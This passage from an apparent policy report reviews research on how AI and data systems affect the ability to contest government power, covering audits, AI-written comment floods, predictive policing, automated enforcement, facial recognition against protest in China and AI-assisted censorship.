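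On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But where auditors had found two violations, the audit cut that chance by 7 percentage points, or 17%, and where they had found three, by almost 14 points. Local radio made the effect stronger. In municipalities with one station, an audit that found two violations cut the mayor's chance by 11 points. Where there was local radio and auditors found no corruption, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only the mayors who turned out worse than they expected. Radio stations were not assigned by lottery, as the audits were, so the radio result is less secure, though it held up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population and political competition.

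By early 2015 the programme had reached 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found that corruption was 8% lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing a first audit. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Where there were local media, an audit of one neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because the news frightened mayors.

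These mayors apparently feared prosecutors more than voters. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal penalties. They found no improvement in ordinary mismanagement. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied officials under the same audits and did find better management, but only in highly corrupt municipalities and only for four years.

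Cheaper auditing could do a lot to reduce corruption. In a simulation by Avis and colleagues, raising the probability of an audit by 10% lowered corruption among first-term mayors by 14.6%. AI could help the same number of auditors cover more places by reading invoices before the auditors set out. Someone would still have to inspect projects such as roads in person, and a prosecutor would have to take the case. Officials don't always act on such findings, as when an Indian tax department failed to cancel the registrations of firms that inspectors had confirmed were fictitious.

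Brazil's audits also had the advantage of being run by the federal government, so the mayors being checked did not control the auditors. Towns were chosen by a lottery that parties and the press could watch, which stopped the federal government from singling out its opponents. A risk-scoring model would probably find more fraud per visit, but whoever chose the scoring criteria could steer auditors towards opposition towns. Keeping some of the selection random would therefore be sensible.

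### AI in the hands of outsiders

AI can already do some of this reading without the government's help. American agencies must publish proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and consider them before finishing the rule. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used AI to examine whether the Environmental Protection Agency had changed the parts of its rules that people had commented on. The study covered 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with about 70,000 usable comments. Software including a language model picked out each obligation in the draft, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, and a model matched comments to it. A text-comparison tool then classified what happened to that obligation in the final rule.

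Fan and Yao checked samples of each step by hand without seeing the software's answers. The software's extraction and matching results agreed closely with theirs. The text-comparison tool was bad at distinguishing changes in wording from changes in what the rule required, so they corrected those labels by hand. An overseer who trusted the whole pipeline would have drawn some conclusions from faulty data.

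The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 52% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, though, the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments. Opposing comments were no more effective than supporting ones. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because some parties have more resources than others to find and contest the clauses that affect them. They could not reliably tell companies from individuals because organisations' names had been removed from the public data. They had to guess from the titles of the comments, and a better model would not have recovered the names.

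People use AI to contest decisions about themselves. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes Dutch objections to municipal property valuations and a sharp rise in people representing themselves in American federal courts. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Someone who received a Robodebt letter today could ask a chatbot to check the arithmetic and draft an appeal. The appeal might not be good, but many recipients of those letters had no lawyer to ask.

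### Fewer visible failures

Lawsuits, complaints and news stories all depend on somebody noticing that a decision was wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI could make people less likely to notice. Chinese emperors had the final say but relied on others to decide which documents reached them. Tang emperors began using palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was slow, and the eunuchs gradually gained the power to delay some reports and put others first. An AI system that retrieves the files and drafts the decision is in a similar position. The official still signs, but approving a polished draft is much easier than reconstructing the evidence behind it. People outside the agency may then never hear of its mistakes.

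To see whether this was plausible, Niu studied ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu tested whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contained any incident from a given country in a given year. The main predictor was the country's score for online public services in a United Nations index the year before. Niu compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for a general trend. A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

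The statistical support is weak. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Another method gave an estimate significant at the 5% level, but it could use only six countries and 48 observations, because the other four countries had incidents either every year or never. With so few countries, one unusual country could produce that result. The score had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and does not claim to show causation.

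Even a solid correlation would have more than one possible explanation. Digital governments may prevent failures, or they may hide or absorb them, and either would leave a clean public record. Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish between the two. The database also includes failures of private companies' AI, so a year without incidents may have little to do with the government. Journalists' interest in AI may also have grown faster in some countries than in others.

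Niu points to Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as harms that built up quietly in highly digital states. These cases show that this can happen, but not that digitisation makes it more common. In both countries, there were warnings well before the end, but the people with the power to act on them did not, so better visibility would have been only part of the remedy.

Niu proposes that, for important decisions, the system log the evidence it retrieved but left out, with a reason for each omission. This proposal is useful whether or not the correlation holds. Unlike the dossier, which describes how a system performs in general, the log would let a reviewer see whether the system had left out evidence that favoured a particular claimant.

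### More submissions than officials can read

The same AI tools that help a claimant write an appeal can help a lobbyist send thousands of letters. In June 2025 the air quality agency for Southern California voted on a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 messages opposing this plan through CiviClick, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. CiviClick advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

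The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. It is not clear how the campaign used AI, or whether the messages decided the vote. The consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments had also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign.

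Britain's health department had a larger problem with its 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, according to a study in the journal *Tobacco Control* that Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises. All but two of these responses answered only three multiple-choice questions, and nearly all opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. News reports called the bots AI, but a simple script can tick boxes. Including these responses would have changed the headline result, but the department left them out and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

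That was probably the right decision, but the researchers could not verify the department's classification. If a government alone decides which responses are fake, it can discard real opposition by labelling it fake. An outside auditor needs access to the raw responses and the detection method to check whether this has happened.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges across many government services in 12 countries and found 84 that officials or credible outsiders blamed on AI. This method cannot establish how much of the increase AI caused, and only some of the surges they charted began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In almost every case, people used AI to write the text but submitted it themselves. Agents that also fill in and submit the forms could push the numbers much higher.

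Governments can respond to AI-aided requests and appeals fastest by making them harder to submit. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official who said that some appeals were so long that staff risked missing the point. Another said that the office had not yet seen many AI-aided appeals, and a third worried about accessibility. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Such requests give a government that wants to avoid scrutiny a respectable reason to charge fees, which may stop a local reporter but will not deter a lobbying firm.

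Requiring proof of identity would keep out invented people without charging real people, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services. But requiring it for public comments would give the government a verified list of its critics, unless a separate body checked identities and passed on only the text.

Agencies can also use AI to read the public comments they receive. Caputo suggests grouping comments by the issue they raise and publishing how much weight each kind gets, so that 10,000 copies of a letter count as a sign of public feeling but not as 10,000 pieces of evidence. Whoever designs the grouping influences which objections officials see, much as the Tang eunuchs influenced what the emperor read. Publishing the original comments alongside the groups would let outsiders repeat the sorting and look for objections it had left out, provided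 they had AI as good as the government's.

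## Policing, automated enforcement and protest

Police forces have too few officers to watch everywhere. Predictive policing uses past data to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved, so that officers can concentrate on those places or people. Place-based systems pick out small areas for extra patrols, while person-based systems score individuals on how likely they are to commit or suffer violence. Better targeting could make the same number of officers more effective, but it could also help an incumbent watch a hostile neighbourhood or an opponent. Most governments also rely on the police to break up protests.

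### Predicting places

Crime clusters in space and time. After a burglary, the risk of another one nearby rises for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. PredPol, once the most widely used American prediction software, borrowed its model from seismology. The model divides a city into boxes 150 metres on a side and estimates a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

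Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, estimated from the past year. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, temporarily adds risk. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. A quiet street with a burglary last night can therefore briefly outrank a street that usually has more crime.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the algorithm and a human crime analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift. A random draw decided which set went to the patrol officers, who did not know which one they had. Over 510 days, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days when officers used them, while the analysts'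 boxes contained 2.2% on the days when officers used those.

Mohler and colleagues derived the trial's better-known figure, a 7.4% reduction in crime, by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the algorithm's days with the analysts'. In the Foothill division, where each method ran for 62 days, there were 346 of these crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. On the algorithm's days, more patrol time was associated with less crime, but the trial did not assign patrol time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, so a quiet day may have led to more patrolling rather than the reverse. On the analysts' days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant, though chance could easily explain the difference between the two estimates. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol.

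Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to predict property crime and tried it in 2012. In three districts, officers received maps of 400-foot squares where the model estimated at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. In three matched districts, police sent special patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. A 2014 evaluation by the research organisation RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

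With only six districts, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The police also failed to hold the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep tactics the same across districts, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the two districts that shared a command and put in the most effort, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, but RAND could not tell whether the tactics or the extra hours were responsible. The predicted squares hardly changed from month to month, so an officer who knew the area may not have learned much from them.

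The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place during the shift, a success rate of under 0.5%. The Los Angeles figure is far higher, but it is the share of crimes that fell in a box, whereas the Plainfield figure is the share of boxes that had a crime. By Plainfield's measure, the Los Angeles algorithm was also right less than 1% of the time, with 81 crimes in roughly 10,000 boxes. Success rates on this measure will be low whoever picks the boxes, because almost any city block will be free of burglary on a given shift.

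Plainfield's police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. The Markup also asked 37 other departments whether any of the company's predictions had led directly to an arrest, and none could identify a case.

Independent evidence remains limited. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a think-tank review, reports that a 2024 survey of 161 studies of place-based prediction found only six that met the survey's top standard. That standard required a randomised field test that accounted for crime moving elsewhere. R Street is more positive about risk terrain modelling, which maps features associated with crime, such as vacant properties and liquor stores. Because the method identifies these features, its results can be useful to people other than the police. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many assaults to vacant lots, and local groups used the results to choose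 sites for housing and well-lit green space.

### Predicting people

In 2013 Chicago's police piloted a list of 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. Local commanders were supposed to intervene before anyone got shot. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those listed were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. The comparison was not randomised, so the listed people may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

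The list then grew, and by 2016, according to R Street, more than 280,000 Chicagoans had scores high enough to attract police attention. Police visited and warned one man, Robert McDaniel, who had only a limited criminal record. The city ended the programme in 2019, after its inspector general criticised unreliable scores, weak controls on access, and consequences for people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

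From 2011 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them children, and sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night. Former deputies said they were told to keep up the pressure until the targets moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme for good.

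The same targeting can also help people. Under an approach called focused deterrence, police and community groups warn the people at highest risk and offer them social services. R Street cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Pasco's deputies had similar information and used it to harass people. An incumbent could use such a programme to harass political opponents, and the accuracy of the targeting would hardly matter, because repeated police visits intimidate innocent and guilty people alike.

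### What police use now

Few American police departments now buy crime prediction software as a separate product, and some places have banned it. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to SoundThinking, which sells a wider range of police software. R Street describes a shift towards facial recognition, body cameras with AI, and real-time crime centres, which combine camera feeds and databases. In Britain, 13 local forces use vans with live facial recognition, according to Sania and colleagues, and the officers operating them have wide discretion to decide when their use is proportionate. West Midlands Police has a model that predicts knife crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites it as an example of hotspot mapping and notes that there has been little research on the accuracy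 and impact of this practice.

The field trials tested simple models from the early 2010s. Current AI can search months of video for one person, read thousands of witness statements and assemble someone's history from scattered files, so the trials are weak evidence of how well police can now find someone. They are better evidence of how police act on predictions, where the police had problems that better software would not have fixed. Shreveport's commanders never agreed on what officers should do in a marked square, and Chicago's police had no clear plan for the people on their list.

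### When patrols produce the data

Police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. Two districts could have the same amount of crime but start with 60 recorded offences in the first and 40 in the second, by chance or because of past policing. Software that sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime would send them all to the first. If the patrols record 10 offences a day there and nobody patrols the second district, the totals after ten days would be 160 and 40. The first district would then appear to have four times as much crime as the second, which would reinforce the software's allocation of patrols.

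The feedback between patrols and crime records is strongest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are. In one widely cited simulation, an algorithm like PredPol's used drug records from Oakland, California, and concentrated patrols in mainly Black neighbourhoods.

In a broader comparison, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with predictive models and with traditional hot-spot maps. Both methods developed feedback loops. The predictive models were more accurate and, on average, less biased, but their bias grew faster, so they might have become the more biased method in a longer simulation. With some models and data, the loop sent extra officers to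 White neighbourhoods. A city therefore cannot assume that returning to hot-spot maps will prevent feedback loops, or that the bias will run in the expected direction. However, these results come from simulations and depend on assumptions about how often patrols detect crime.

The most direct correction is to account for the number of patrols. Suppose police have recorded 60 offences in one district and 40 in another, and they send six patrols a day to the first and four to the second. If each patrol finds one offence, the totals after ten days are 120 and 80. The first district still has 60% of recorded offences, so the original error remains even though patrols found crime at the same rate in both places. Dividing the new offences by the number of patrols corrects this, giving one per patrol in each district. But if every patrol goes to the first district, there is no rate to calculate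 for the second, so a force has to send some officers to places that the software rates as low-risk.

Another option is to use only crimes that the public reports, not those that patrols discover. This breaks the loop but introduces a different bias. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation based on Bogotá, which predicted fewer hot spots than actual crime justified in districts where victims seldom went to the police. People who distrust the police could get less protection as a result.

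A third method changes the model's objective so that it penalises unequal police attention to different racial groups as well as rewarding accuracy. This makes the model somewhat less accurate. PredPol declined to adopt an alternative version of its algorithm that researchers had proposed. Its chief executive told The Markup (2021) that the change would reduce protection for the vulnerable neighbourhoods where crime did most harm. Elected officials would normally decide a real trade-off like this, but the company also chose not to pass the research on to the police departments that used its software.

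A feedback loop between policing and recorded crime can arise without a political motive. But once it exists, an incumbent who wants to police an opposition stronghold heavily can cite the crime figures as justification, and residents would need the patrol records to show that the policing had produced those figures.

### Enforcing every rule

Police cannot pursue every offence, so prediction helps them choose which to pursue. Cheap surveillance and automated paperwork could reduce the need to choose. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on how AI could concentrate presidential power, calls the result "perfect enforcement".

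His argument begins with the size of American law, which includes thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations. Prosecutors and agencies have therefore always had to let most violations go. American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce, largely because agencies have to ration their resources. This discretion leaves room for mercy and common sense. Legislators also write laws with it in mind, and can set a harsh penalty expecting prosecutors to save it for serious cases.

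For example, a legislature might set a $500 fine for an offence that police notice once in every 50 times, so offenders pay an average of $10 per offence. If cameras and software catch every offence, the average rises to $500 without the legislature voting for a harsher law, and somebody who commits the offence once a week owes $26,000 a year.

Rozenshtein thinks the American constitution would offer little protection against total enforcement of the law. The president must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and could argue that this duty permits total enforcement, or even requires it once the technology exists. Treating identical violations identically might satisfy equal protection, and if software makes fewer mistakes than officials, it might also satisfy due process.

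He presents this as largely possible with current technology, but detecting a violation is only the first step, since arrests still need officers and trials need judges. Near-complete enforcement is therefore likely to come first where a computer can impose the penalty automatically, such as by issuing a fine, suspending a licence or stopping a payment. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this with very simple software. Total enforcement could also provoke a backlash. If every driver got a ticket for every rolling stop, voters would probably demand a change in the law, and a government facing elections would have reason to make one.

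Selective enforcement is a bigger danger to contestability than uniform enforcement, because it spares most voters. A government could use AI to detect almost every violation and then prosecute only the cases that suit it. Most adults have probably broken some tax, planning or traffic rule. With a searchable record of these violations, officials could pick an opposition donor or a journalist and then look for an offence. The charge would be genuine, and each case would look like ordinary law enforcement.

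To challenge a prosecution as selective in an American court, defendants generally have to show that the government did not prosecute similar people, and they seldom have the evidence. An automated system that detected their offence would also hold records of others who had committed it, so access to those records could make selective prosecution much easier to prove. Without that access, automation would help only the prosecutor. It would also move discretion from thousands of officers and local prosecutors to the few people who decide which flagged cases go forward.

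### Merged records and immigration enforcement

Rozenshtein's main example is immigration. He imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically generates an enforcement action against each. The US government has not built anything that complete, but since 2025 it has been linking the records such a system would need.

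In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share more of their unclassified data. The following month, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ICE also hired the software company Palantir to build a system for selecting and tracking people to deport. ICE then asked the IRS about some 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them.

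The courts have stopped some of this sharing. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the IRS had probably broken the law that keeps tax records confidential, and suspended the arrangement. In the states that sued, another judge had blocked ICE from using records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He later allowed it to use basic details, such as addresses, starting in January 2026.

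The IRS found a usable match for fewer than 4% of the people ICE asked about, so having two large databases does not by itself let a government enforce a rule against everyone in them. Sharing the data may also weaken the state. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and had reason to think that the IRS would not pass their details to immigration officers. If they stop filing, the government loses both their addresses and revenue. Sick people may likewise avoid a public health programme that could help ICE find them.

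Legal limits on one database do not necessarily apply to another. Flock Safety, a private American company, runs a network of licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities for customers that include businesses, residents' associations and local police. Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing arrangements have let federal agencies get around state laws on the use of this data. Users have to record a reason for each search, but many entries are too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was legitimate. The network also draws on national police databases that are often out of date, which can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

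Tax, health and number-plate records cover citizens as well as immigrants, so an official who can look up where a deportable person lives or drives can do the same for a political opponent. Lawfully deporting people who have no right to stay, which voters may have wanted, does not by itself entrench anyone. But immigrants are an easy group to start with, because those without citizenship cannot vote against the officials who build the system. This fits Mann's warning that greater state reach makes arbitrary power over marginal groups more likely, even in a democracy.

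### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence on whether AI helps governments suppress protest comes mainly from one study of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three datasets. The first covers 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, which an automated database extracted from news reports. These include political demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, as well as protests. The second comes from almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security bodies and facial-recognition companies. The third covers the software that these companies released and exported.

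Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its public security bodies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

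Something else, such as a local economic shock, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather, which can affect whether a planned protest goes ahead but has no obvious direct connection with a police department's software budget. They used an algorithm to select the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted by the weather was also followed by more purchases. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, but it depends on how the method randomly splits the data. Across 100 splits the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

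Whether the technology worked was harder to establish. Police buy more facial recognition where they have had unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how much weather that favors protest affected unrest in different places. If facial recognition deters protesters, the same weather should produce less unrest where police already have more of the technology.

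A one-standard-deviation increase in a place's stock of public-security AI cut the effect of weather that tends to bring unrest by about a quarter. If such weather would bring eight extra incidents to a place with an average stock, it would bring about six to a place with the larger stock. When the researchers measured AI together with high-resolution cameras, the same increase cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that being able to identify people in the footage matters more than recording them.

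Although the weather was random, prefectures did not buy AI at random, and those that bought more might have been richer or better run, and so less prone to unrest for other reasons. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with AI bought by hospitals, schools, public banks and other bodies outside public security. If good local government explained the result, this AI should also have been associated with a weaker link between weather and unrest, but its estimated effect was small and not statistically significant. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and controlling for police hiring barely changed it.

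A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the study, describes this as a cut in the number of police, but the published article measured only new hires. The change in hiring still suggests that software was replacing some of the work of officers on the street, which would let a ruler control crowds with fewer officers and depend less on their willingness to do it.

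The evidence on suppression is weaker than the evidence on purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result is significant only at the 10% level. In the test that combines AI with cameras, places with more of both had more unrest when the weather was average, perhaps because police had correctly expected trouble there. The data also record contracts rather than use, so although Beraja and colleagues mention anecdotes of police identifying new faces at a protest or tracking suspects in daily life, they could not observe which of these practices reduced unrest. A smaller response of unrest to the weather also does not mean that total unrest fell by the same proportion.

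The researchers caution that they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, though they add the word "yet" in brackets. The Communist Party controlled the country for decades before facial recognition existed. They do claim that the technology has become one component of the party's coercive power. Local unrest is also a limited measure of entrenchment. A strike or a land dispute rarely threatens the national government, and preventing one does not show that the police could stop a nationwide uprising or a split within the leadership.

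Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the companies. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give firms money and access to large amounts of data, which they can use to build other products. Autocracies often discourage innovation because entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize what they create. In facial recognition, however, the state's desire for control seems to have encouraged innovation, because protest led to purchases that paid for better technology.

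### Russia and the export market

Officials promoted Sfera, a facial recognition system in Moscow's metro, as a modern and convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues cite reports that, as of 2022, police had also used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

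The system draws on passport files and other government records. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data, but exempts law enforcement and the security services. A count of 141 detentions cannot show how many other people stayed at home, and Russia had harsh laws against protest anyway. The case still shows how easily a government can use a public service for political ends when no court or regulator can stop it.

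Police can do great harm without especially advanced AI. In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects biometric, medical, electricity and location data on the Uyghur minority, and some of the cameras connected to it run software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. Yet Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom the authorities detained. The system could do great harm because it covered so much of people's lives and because the people it flagged had no effective way to object.

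Other governments can buy some of this technology. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms they studied. Among firms whose first contract came from a prefecture with recent unrest, those hired by a security body were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than those hired by another part of government, which the researchers describe as a tripling. But only about 1% of firms with such security contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. That is at most a dozen or so companies, so a few unusual firms could have strongly influenced the estimate.

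China is one of several sellers, and not every buyer wants to suppress protest. The international deals behind the export data include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, German security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Macao and the Chinese mainland, and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. The study did not measure whether unrest fell in the countries that bought Chinese systems.

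Countries that adopt the software Chinese police use may not get the same results, because Chinese police also rely on cameras and identity records. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. To match a face in a crowd to a name, police need a photograph of that person on file and a good camera in the right place. A government with an incomplete identity register would have to improve it first, perhaps through the same registration drives that help it pay pensions and collect taxes.

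## Censorship and government influence over information

Online censorship can keep people from gathering at all by hiding how many others are angry or where they plan to meet, whereas facial recognition helps police deal with people who have already gathered. The censor must first collect what people write, which is easy for a company that runs a platform. Keyword filters, statistical models or human readers then sort the posts. The company can delete an unwanted post, hold it back for review, or rank it so low that few people see it. It can also block the author's account or give the author's details to the police.

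The Chinese government leaves most censorship to internet companies, and can fine or close those that do it badly. Most of the evidence on censorship comes from China because researchers have studied its system more closely than any other.

### What Chinese censors removed

Chinese censors read many posts by hand and usually took up to a day to delete one. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used this delay to download posts with software soon after they were published and check later which were gone. In the first half of 2011, they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites. Overall, about 13% of posts disappeared.

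They then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. For each burst, they compared the share of posts that censors removed with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the event had what they call collective action potential, meaning that it involved a protest, a person who had organised one, or the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests before. The share fell slightly when the event was a new government policy or other news.

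Harsh criticism of the government and its leaders did not make deletion more likely. During protests, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticised it. They also removed many posts about a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, which began with a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had brought crowds out. The main exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which were also heavily censored.

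This method could not detect posts that websites blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites in 2013. They used each account to write about two events, praising the government in one post and criticising it in the other, and randomised the combinations. Writing about a collective action event, such as a village protest over land, raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points compared with writing about other news. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference.

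The experiment also showed how poor the censorship software of the time was. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held back at least some posts for review, and 63% of the posts they held never appeared. But this software, which seemed to work by matching keywords, was slightly more likely to stop posts that supported the government than posts that opposed it. Almost all the extra censorship of protest posts came from human readers.

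*Dilemma of Criticism* reports that some researchers instead argue that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both explanations could hold, since a government may tolerate complaints on a local forum about a tax while keeping a damaging story out of the newspapers. The two studies by King and colleagues describe China in 2011 and 2013, and they cannot count what people were too frightened to write. They do show that a government can leave much criticism online, and learn from it, while still making protest harder.

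### Coordination and belief

Censorship can keep people from acting together even when it doesn't change their opinions. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 voters want the mayor gone, but each will protest only if they expect at least 100 others to come. If censors hide every sign of a planned protest, all 600 will stay home, but they would still vote the mayor out in a fair election with a secret ballot.

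Propaganda might instead persuade 150 of the 600 that the mayor is doing well. The remaining 450 could still hold a large protest, but the mayor would now win the election. So blocking coordination is especially useful to a ruler who does not face real elections, while an elected incumbent has more to gain from changing beliefs. The deletions King, Pan and Roberts measured were mainly aimed at coordination.

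### Fear, friction and flooding

In her book *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts distinguishes three ways of controlling information. Fear works through the threat of punishment. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to find, for example by slowing a website or removing it from search results. Flooding surrounds unwelcome information with so much other material that people get distracted or can't tell what matters.

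Fear works only if people know about the threat, but the threat also tells them what the government wants to hide and may anger them. A government also cannot credibly threaten hundreds of millions of users. It can reserve threats for journalists and activists, and rely on friction and flooding for everyone else. Friction can be effective even if it doesn't stop a determined reader. If a post about tomorrow's march takes two days to get through review, most people will miss the march.

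Flooding may also go unnoticed. In a later study of leaked emails from a local propaganda office, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these posts praised the country or changed the subject rather than arguing with critics.

### What language models change

In the 2010s, Chinese censors' main problem was how much they had to read. To learn how websites handled this, King and colleagues set up a Chinese discussion site, closed to the public, and asked their suppliers how to censor it. The suppliers advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

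Companies can now buy software that does much of the work of censorship. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built censorship systems for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller firms. Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, so even a small forum needs such a system. In Baidu's product, models screen each item first and block it, slow it down or queue it for a person to read. Users who repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score that brings heavier penalties.

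For China, the saving on wages may matter less than it seems. Advertisements for censors in 2025 most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At those rates, 50,000 to 75,000 censors would cost very roughly $250 million to $760 million a year, which an industry of that size could afford. Cheap automated censorship would matter more to a poorer government, or one that could not recruit tens of thousands of reliable censors.

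The range of material that censors can monitor has changed more. Ryan and colleagues describe systems that check images, speech, video and live streams as well as text, and Tencent's system can also monitor group chats in workplace software. The Chinese state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages. Private companies had little reason to build such models, because the markets are small.

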